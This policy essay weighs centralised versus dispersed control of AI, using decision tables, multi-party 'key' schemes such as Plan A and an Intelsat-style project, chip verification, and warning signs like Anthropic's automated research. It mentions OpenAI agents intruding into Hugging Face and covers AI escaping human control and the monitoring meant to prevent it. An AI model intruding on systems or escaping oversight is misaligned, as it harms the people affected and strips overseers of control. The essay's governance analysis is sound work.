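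Forecasts about concentrated power are no more reassuring. The institute's 2026 panel gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Even with practical precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, and did the same for the centralisation of power. Their figures are high partly because the threshold for catastrophe was low. Losses of more than $100 billion qualified, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

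### A decision table

Policymakers can work out how likely superintelligence would have to be to justify each policy, even if they can't agree on how likely it is. Suppose the future is either a superintelligence world, where somebody will soon build a system that could escape human control, or a normal world, where AI remains a general-purpose tool. The mixed policy below might restrict a few of the most capable models and leave the rest widely available. The losses are invented for illustration, and each is an average that allows for the chance that the policy fails.

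| Policy | Loss in a superintelligence world | Loss in a normal world |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | 20 | 40 |
| Dispersal | 100 | 10 |
| Mixed policy | 60 | 15 |

If p is the probability of the superintelligence world, the expected losses are

central control: 20p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 20p

dispersal: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

mixed policy: 60p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 45p

Dispersal has the lowest expected loss if p is below 11%, the mixed policy if p is between 11% and 38%, and central control if p is higher. Someone who puts p at 15% and someone who puts it at 35% would therefore both choose the mixed policy, so a rough probability may be enough. None of the surveys measured exactly this probability. The closest figure is perhaps the 35% for AI having a greater impact than electricity, but AI could have such an impact and stay under human control.

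Anyone who rejects probabilities altogether needs a different rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that one option is rarely best in every possible state of the world, and describes two rules for choosing when none is. One is maximin, under which the policymaker chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which concerns models of the climate and the economy, says this rule is often too conservative.

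The other rule is minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given world is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that world. The policymaker chooses the policy whose largest regret across the possible worlds is smallest.

| Policy | Regret in a superintelligence world | Regret in a normal world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Dispersal | 80 | 0 | 80 |
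| Mixed policy | 40 | 5 | 40 |

By this rule central control is the best choice.

Climate researchers have used minimax regret where experts dispute which model is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 versions of a climate-economy model, finds the best policy for each, and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them all. Within each version it still uses ordinary expected values. AI policymakers could do something similar, since they may be able to estimate how many hospitals will install a patch even if they can't estimate the chance of superintelligence.

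Minimax regret isn't neutral, however. In this example it leads to the same choice as assuming that the two worlds are equally likely, which is a controversial estimate. The result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a government could subsidise the release of every model, for a gain of 5 in a normal world and a loss of 300 in a superintelligence world. The subsidy's largest regret would be 300 − 20 = 280, so minimax regret would rule it out. But adding this option raises the best result in a normal world to a gain of 5. Central control's largest regret therefore rises to 45, and the mixed policy becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 40.

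### The price of entrenched rule

The loss of 40 for central control in a normal world applies if the controllers do harm but people can eventually remove them. If AI helped the controllers make their rule permanent, as in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, the loss might be 80. The next table shows the effect of this higher loss. The middle row uses a weighted average of the two losses, with a 25% chance that control becomes entrenched.

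| Loss from central control in a normal world | Mixed policy has the lowest expected loss | Central control has the lowest expected loss | Best choice by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (removable) | 11% to 38% | above 38% | Central control |
| 50 (25% chance of entrenchment) | 11% to 47% | above 47% | Tie between central control and the mixed policy |
| 80 (entrenched) | 11% to 62% | above 62% | Mixed policy |

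Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 50% should choose central control in the first row and the mixed policy in the last. The choice therefore depends as much on the estimated harm of concentrated power as on the chance of superintelligence. The forecasts don't include an estimate of that harm. For example, the 25% figure for democracies becoming authoritarian covers every cause, so it doesn't show how much a licensing law or a merger of AI projects would add to the risk.

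In 2026, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a plan for a controlled slowdown and argued about how much harm central control would do if AI is a normal technology. One thought a slowdown would then mostly mean living with existing problems for a few more years. Another replied that this ignores the side effects of enforcement, and imagined armed agents searching for illegal data centres. The first reader would estimate much less harm than the second, and neither has much evidence.

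The losses also reflect the disagreements about values that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Someone who thinks it unjust to require a licence to build AI would assign a larger loss to central control, even if no official ever abused that control.

The mixed policy does well here only because half-measures are assumed to be partly effective. If its loss in a superintelligence world were 90 instead of 60, and central control's loss in a normal world were still 40, the mixed policy would not be best at any probability, and the best choice would switch directly from dispersal to central control at 27%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that compromise is unlikely to work would then be right. In this example, the mixed policy is never the best choice once its loss in a superintelligence world exceeds about 87, so the claim holds only if half-measures fail almost completely against superintelligence.

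### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research into how attackers use AI. The original table supports this. If superintelligence is 25% likely, the mixed policy is best, with an expected loss of about 26. A government that knew in advance which world it was in, and chose accordingly, would have an expected loss of only 12.5. Real research would reveal much less than that, and a government can act on later findings only if it can still change its policy.

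Suppose a fifth of each loss occurs in the first five years, after which everyone learns which world they live in. A government that can then switch to the best policy suffers only a fifth of the regret. For removable central control in a normal world, regret falls from 30 to 6, and for reversible dispersal in a superintelligence world it falls from 80 to 16. If central control is removable but dispersal is permanent, regret is 6 for control and 80 for dispersal, which strongly favours control. If control is entrenched but dispersal is reversible, regret is 70 for control and 16 for dispersal, which strongly favours dispersal. However, the example is too favourable to dispersal, because a superintelligence might do all its harm before anyone could respond.

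Dispersal is easy to reverse in some forms and impossible in others. A developer can switch off a model it offers online, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but can't recall published weights. It can therefore move from online access to published weights, but not back. The harm from published weights may still shrink as defenders adapt, though probably more slowly in biology than in software.

Central control also varies in how easily it can be removed. When the American government gave up most of its encryption controls, and later when it lifted the suspension of Anthropic's models, companies, courts or voters outside the controlling body could still press for a change. Control is hardest to remove when it weakens the people who would remove it, as a single AI project might if it had the best systems and no competitors.

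Extinction is the only outcome certain to be permanent. People under an entrenched government might one day overthrow it, though their chances would be worse if it relied on AI instead of soldiers and officials.

Waiting can also remove options. The AI Futures Project gives the example of antibiotics, which doctors prescribed so freely for decades that some bacteria now resist almost all of them. It thinks basic precautions against superintelligence would be worthwhile even if the crisis were several decades away. The same applies to concentrated power, because a government that waits until one company is far ahead may no longer be able to restrain it.

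A policymaker who is unsure about both threats therefore has reason to demand the strongest evidence before publishing the weights of a model with dangerous new abilities or giving any single body control over AI that nobody else can revoke.

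## Regimes that divide control among several parties

Control is easier to revoke if nobody holds all of it. Several proposals would centralise a few powers over AI, especially the power to halt training, and leave the rest with many companies and countries. They would also divide the central powers among several holders, much as a bank may require two managers' keys to open a vault. The protection this offers depends on how independent the holders are, and on whether they must agree to start a project or to stop one.

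### Two keys out of three

Suppose three institutions hold keys to a large data centre, and each has an independent 10% chance of capture, meaning that somebody who wants to run a forbidden project gains control of it. If any two keys are enough, the chance that captured holders can authorise the project is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With a single holder, the chance would be 10%. Requiring all three keys cuts it to 0.1% but lets any one holder block legitimate work. The table assumes that each holder also has an independent 10% chance of refusing a legitimate project, through capture or bad judgement.

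| Rule | Chance of authorising a forbidden project | Chance of blocking a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree works better than relying on a single holder, both for blocking a forbidden project and for allowing a legitimate one. Requiring all three makes sense if the forbidden project would be ruinous and the legitimate one can wait.

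If a data centre needs signatures from three parties to keep running, any one of them can halt a dangerous project by refusing to sign. A hostile party can use the same veto to cut off every hospital that relies on the data centre.

These figures also assume that the holders are captured independently. A coup, or a flaw in software that all three use, could lead to the capture of all three at once. In the next table, each holder's total chance of capture is still 10%, but part of that chance comes from a single event in which all three are captured.

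| Chance of an event that captures all three | Forbidden project, two of three | Forbidden project, all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A 1% chance of a shared failure makes the strictest rule, which requires all three keys, about eleven times as risky. At 5%, requiring the third key hardly helps, and at 10%, three holders are no safer than one. Holders can also collude even if nobody has captured them. For example, two governments that distrust each other might still agree to allow AI surveillance of their critics.

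### How Plan A would work

The most detailed design of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent AI systems from rapidly automating AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with the chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. The governments would let them sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would find many of the others through sales records. The team expects to trace 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres,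 and each country's auditors could check the monitoring equipment in the other's.

Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use models at that level to work on alignment.

The plan's most unusual feature is "total research transparency", which Daniel Kokotajlo describes in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish how they train their models, along with running logs of activity in their research data centres. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Companies would also keep their models' weights private, so that terrorists who used the models could not strip out the safeguards. Kokotajlo expects companies in many countries to catch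 up with the leaders once they can read the leaders' methods and nobody can race ahead.

Each side could also disable the other's new data centres. Chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of war than a missile strike on Virginia would carry. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on rivals' ability to sabotage each other, but under Plan A both sides would build that ability into the agreement. Every new data centre would in effect need two keys out of two. If each government had an independent 10% chance of capture, there would be a 1% chance that both were captured and a 19% chance that at least one was, which would be enough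 to shut the data centre down.

Other countries would join over a year or two and form what the scenario calls the Consortium. It would also limit the growth of industry. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes a cap of fourfold growth a year in the production of robots and compute. Under this cap the United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. All citizens, employed or not, would get part of the proceeds of growth as a "citizen's dividend". According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

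### Who would decide what is too dangerous?

A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make compute visible but has no procedure for deciding what the two countries should do with what they see. A member of the team behind the plan replies in the comments that they debated how much structure to impose and deliberately left most of it to diplomacy. They would welcome a better structure, but think even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present race.

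Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company trying a new method that lets AI systems learn quickly on the job but also breaks the usual alignment techniques. Everyone can see this in the published logs. China's regulator decides that the method is safe, but the United States disagrees. The United States can then complain, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the compute on both sides.

Tom Davidson has pointed out that this last resort has a weakness, because a country that destroys its rival's compute can expect to lose its own. Suppose losing its compute would do a country 20 units of harm, and a rival's superintelligence would do it 100. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance of that superintelligence is above 20%. If hospitals, factories and government offices later come to depend on AI, so that losing it would do 60 units of harm, the chance has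 to exceed 60%. The threat therefore becomes less believable as Plan A succeeds in spreading AI. Kokotajlo regards the prospect of such harm as useful, because it keeps governments from destroying compute over a trade dispute. But he concedes that a new president might decide that the other countries are bluffing and go ahead with superintelligence.

He is most afraid that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake. Publishing the research should help, since rival companies and academics would have the evidence and a motive to find fault. If auditors visited monthly, a developer could do as it liked for weeks between visits. Still, he would be very happy with several independent auditors if full publication proved politically impossible.

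The AI policy specialist Séb Krier accuses the team of planning an economy in which a small elite decides what research is allowed and creates artificial scarcity. The team replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the deal creates no global planner, and that everyone would see the evidence behind any ban on research. Each country would regulate its own companies. This answers the charge of a single world regulator better than the charge of scarcity. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion. The officials who distributed them could use them to enrich their friends, even if the public could read every research log.

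Kokotajlo admits that transparency alone would not stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. His team has run about ten war games that begin with the two governments already interested in such a deal, and on average these went much better than its other games. But a two-key rule does not prevent a forbidden action that both keyholders want. In one of these games, the AI systems were well aligned, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them.

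A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the companies would stay private. The reader argues that if a president believed superintelligence was close, nationalising the companies would be simpler and more popular than regulating them under a treaty. Plan A could then turn into two national projects that monitor each other.

Another commenter on an AI Futures Project announcement on LessWrong objects to the openness itself, because somebody might publish a method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, making limits on data centres useless. The commenter would restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese researchers constantly present in American laboratories and vice versa. A participant replies that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. Neither openness nor secrecy protects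 a treaty based on limiting chips once dangerous AI no longer needs many of them. Plan A aims to delay that moment by having progress come more from added computing power than from better methods.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy requires. He reports that AI 2040's authors individually put the chance of the plan's adoption at 3 to 15%, though Kokotajlo remembered the range as 5 to 20%. The authors also see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the plan has only about a 5% chance of being adopted and then lasting ten years without serious impairment. Those odds are too low to rely on, though they don't justify rejecting the plan if the alternatives are worse,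 as its authors believe.

### If progress is slower than the authors expect

Alexander writes that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything and none of this really matters". A reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that it would matter, because the plan would delay those inventions and make the world worse for no reason. Another wonders how the team would adapt, since preparing well for superintelligence differs from preparing well for AI as a normal technology.

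Some of the plan's restrictions would be a small burden in that world. A limit on capability does no harm if developers can't reach it, and a cap of fourfold growth a year does not restrain an industry that is growing by 50% a year. Kokotajlo estimates that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion.

Other costs would arise even if AI developed slowly. In the scenario, AI development halts for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up verification. If AI would otherwise add one percentage point a year to economic growth, a six-month delay would leave output about 0.5% lower. That is $500 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy, roughly the size of the world's. The loss would be smaller if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is the slow part, because companies could spend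 the six months learning to use the models they already had.

Publishing all research would have greater drawbacks. Companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors could copy at once, and the United States would lose its lead over China in methods, though not in chips. China could also shut off AI that American hospitals used every day, and the United States could do the same to China. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, both countries would have accepted that vulnerability to prevent something that was never going to happen. They could dismantle the arrangement later, but the discoveries would remain public.

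### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the central power to a single project with several owners, modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began operating communications satellites in the 1960s. The note is a work in progress, and its author tentatively prefers such a project to the feasible alternatives. By contrast, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, in another Forethought note, is that merging western projects would probably do more harm than good. The author shares their worry about concentrated power but thinks that several democracies would be less likely to establish a dictatorship than one government acting alone.

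The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Member states could not use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's approval. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it would be far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

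Equity would determine each country's votes. The United States would have 52%, and the other founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries that obeyed the rules. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone and veto all others. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

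The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the second condition, which matters because companies would get no votes for their shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to make even the major decisions alone.

The project would safeguard the technology independently of the votes by encrypting the model's weights and giving each founder a part. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of being captured, six or more would be captured about once in 16,000 cases. But the founders are the United States and eight of its close allies, four of which belong to its Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, so American pressure could work on several at once.

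Founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The switches are meant as protection in case the United States tried to seize the project. If any one leader could use a switch alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of using it without good reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 8.6% a year.

### Non-profit laboratories and weekly signatures

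In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories that would work on safe AI, and on defences against dangerous AI, under multilateral oversight. He wanted several laboratories so that if one lost control of a system or fell into the wrong hands, the others might be able to respond. Whether they could would depend on the kind of failure. Having more laboratories also creates more places where a disaster could start, so the others would have to be able to contain it. Non-profit status would remove the commercial pressure to release models early, but it would not restrain companies outside the network.

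In *d/acc*, Buterin would prefer to begin with rules that make people liable for harm. If those weren't strong enough, he would require industrial AI hardware to contain a trusted chip that stopped it from running unless three international bodies signed a permission each week. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. By withholding permission, they could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Ordinary people's computers would be exempt.

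One signature would cover every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one company and spare another. This would prevent the kind of favouritism that people feared when the American government suspended access to Fable 5. But it would also make the pause a clumsy response to a single reckless developer, because everyone would have to stop. The weekly renewals also create a risk of interruption. If each body had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign each week, because of a dispute or a cyberattack, the chance of at least one interruption in a year would be about 14%.

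| Design | Who can start a project | Who can stop it | Who can inspect it | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Companies, within a limit both countries set | Their own regulator, or the rival country by disabling new compute | The public for research, foreign auditors for data centres | Companies, and citizens through a dividend |
| Forethought's Intelsat model | The joint project through its contractors | The project's voters, or founders with kill switches | The project oversees large training runs by members | Investors, with 10% for countries that obey the rules |
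| Bengio's network | Non-profit laboratories | The laboratories and their multilateral overseers | The overseers | No private owners |
| Buterin's hardware pause | Anyone with working hardware | Any one of three international bodies | Somebody has to check the chips, but not what they compute | The same companies as now |

### How much inspectors would have to see

All these designs, except perhaps Bengio's network, rely on compute being easier to check than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Inspectors could check how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is and how much goes to training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. A data-centre chip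 such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, and linking many small chips together works badly. The largest training run yet spread across scattered computers reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that careless regulation of compute could threaten privacy and centralise power. How intrusive such regulation becomes depends partly on how long it has to last. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs a frontier-scale run today would need a thousandth of that computation in a little over six years. Inspectors would then have to look beyond large data centres or give up. Alexander accepts this, which is one reason he wants Plan A to finish within a decade or two.

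Hidden chips are a smaller problem at first. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, its monitored projects would still have about 66 times as many chips as the secret project. Kokotajlo adds that if a secret project could build a superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the leading companies could do it in months, so anyone who believes this should fear the present race even more.

Under Plan A, the Consortium would also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and monitor it there. Kokotajlo also suggests "privacy-preserving auditing", in which an AI agent searches the data on a person's own device to answer one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then deletes itself. He presents this as a limit on existing surveillance. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubts that the limit would hold against a president who wanted to be a dictator, and Kokotajlo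 agrees that governments might use the auditing to justify collecting more data. The auditing has little to do with verifying a treaty, and the two governments could leave it out.

Buterin's design needs the least information about what people do with AI. Inspectors would have to make sure every industrial machine contained a genuine trusted chip, but would not have to read anyone's research.

### When a member leaves

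Alexander cites two arms agreements as a warning. The limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons under START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A's 48% chance of failure over ten years is spread evenly, it is about 6% a year, or 73% over twenty years. A longer slowdown gives researchers more time but is less likely to last.

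If a country leaves the deal, Plan A calls for destroying the compute that countries have added since the deal began. Otherwise a renewed race would start with far more chips than before. At fourfold growth a year, the supply increases tenfold in 20 months. But better methods for using chips would remain after the chips were destroyed. If methods improved threefold a year, the chips left over from before the deal could do 243 times as much after five years. Slower progress in methods, which Plan A favors, would reduce this figure, but a race that resumed after several years would still be faster than the one the deal had interrupted.

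Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. A country that left and trained large models without permission would lose access to the project's AI and to all AI-related trade. This might deter New Zealand, but it might not deter the United States, which would have half the data centres and probably the contractors' staff. The other founders would have to disable those data centres before the United States secured them. If four founders left and kept their parts of the weights, the remaining five could not use the model either, because that takes six.

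Bengio's network could survive the loss of one laboratory if the others were equally capable, but they could not take back what that laboratory's researchers knew. In Buterin's system, if one body withdrew, every machine would stop until someone replaced that body. A government could escape the system if it could make its own AI hardware without the trusted chip.

### Who is left out

Plan A begins with two governments. Kokotajlo says they would consult other countries from the start, but admits that the scenario is vague about how much power those countries would have. Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. In the scenario, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans. Kokotajlo describes this as a concession to political reality and would like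 the payments to become equal in the long run. People who want to run and alter models on their own computers would also lose out, because companies would not publish the weights.

The Forethought paper calls its own choice of nine founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. It leaves out Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, because this might make China more willing to join, though only as an ordinary member. The 10% of equity set aside for obedient countries would be divided half equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would receive about 0.08% of the equity. Because a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, most countries would receive money from the project but have no say in how it is run.

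Bengio's proposal and Buterin's raise the same problem in another form, because somebody has to choose the overseers or the three signatories. Three bodies that all depended on American funding would be formally separate but might still fail together.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

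The talks ended a two-year gap in official contact on AI safety. A column in Jewish World Review two weeks earlier had argued that each side should aim to learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to prevent needless suspicion, a simpler goal than a package deal. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends that the two sides share information and research first, and discuss red lines only after they have built some trust. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to go further by producing joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and preparing the means of verifying them.

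Talks and an incident channel are not a Plan A, because they don't let either government inspect or halt the other's projects. But the channel could help in an emergency like the intrusion into Hugging Face, if the victim were in one country and the AI agents were running in the other. How much it helped would depend on how quickly a company told its own government, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI took days to discover that its agents were responsible.

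Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because China would have more reason to believe in American restraint if it could already see it. He also thinks that, for a later agreement, it matters more that the Chinese government knows where China's chips are than that the American government does. China can't prove that it is complying if smugglers have brought in chips its government hasn't counted. He therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

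## When to tighten control, and who decides

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to spread power over AI "for now", but to get better at changing course in case AI doesn't develop as they expect. They don't say what should prompt the change. A government that took this advice would need an agreed sign that it is time to tighten control, somebody with the authority to act, and enough time to do so before the danger arrived.

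### Signs that people could watch

| Sign | Recent reading | Who measures it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 | Anthropic, and METR by invitation | Only with the company's permission |
| Length of tasks AI can do alone | Doubling about every eight months for hacking tasks, by AISI's estimate of December 2025 | Outside testers and developers | Yes, for released models |
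| Perplexity (how well a model predicts text) | Improving again at OpenAI after a long plateau | OpenAI | Not yet, because the test uses OpenAI's private code |
| Thresholds in developers' safety policies | Anthropic may have crossed one in July 2026 | The developer | Partly |
| Incidents | The intrusion into Hugging Face | Victims, researchers and developers | Often, though the cause may stay hidden |

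The automation of AI research matters most to the dispute between the two camps. The AI Futures Project expects it to lead to superintelligence, and Narayanan has said that his framework could stop applying if recursive self-improvement occurs.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measures this itself, and developers have no standard method that would make their figures comparable.

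The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its main estimate was that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

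Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, research might be going only twice as fast. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would take about half the time. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and their estimates came from informal polls and interviews.

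Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

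The length of tasks that AI can do alone is easier for outsiders to measure. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. They need no help from the developer if the model is publicly available, but the strongest models often aren't. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. Tests of public models might therefore miss the acceleration that a trigger is supposed to detect.

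OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on a capability limit and not to exceed it until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, then

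perplexity = e^loss

which gives 2.7 and 2.5. GPT-4 was on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely options. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which ones.

Perplexity has a serious flaw as a trigger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Companies also test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki himself wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

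Incidents are the hardest sign to dispute, and their victims can report them. But a serious incident means some harm has already happened, and companies may not publicise the near misses that could give earlier warning. Business Today reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August, or at least 21,000 actions. Some were probably harmless, but only Anthropic can find out how many.

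### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is to act on a measured threshold. The company set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, but the threshold does not call for a halt.

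Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just below two but said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

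With figures this close to the threshold, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so a regulator could not act if it had to show that Anthropic was above it. If the burden were instead on Anthropic to show that it was below, the company would have to take the promised precautions.

More disruptive responses could require stronger evidence. Better security and monitoring cause relatively little disruption if the alarm is false, so a plausible crossing should be enough to require them. Stopping a company's training altogether is much more disruptive and should need stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is ruinous. If every response required the same evidence, officials would have to choose between acting too late and acting too harshly.

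### Whether the warning would come in time

METR published its findings on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the July models it had reviewed. That was quick by government standards, but by the time the public learned about those models, Anthropic had finished training two better ones.

The faster AI improves, the more it changes while people decide what to do. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would occur during decisions of different lengths.

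| Decision | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at 20 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order issued in a week | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Assessment like METR's, in 11 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| Law passed in a year | 2 years | 20 years |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that legislatures are slow compared with AI. He likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The table shows why people who share this worry find executive power attractive, since an emergency order is the only one of the three decisions that might still be timely at 20 times the old pace. But a president who can stop an AI company within a week can also use that power against a company he dislikes, and might want to keep it after the danger has passed.

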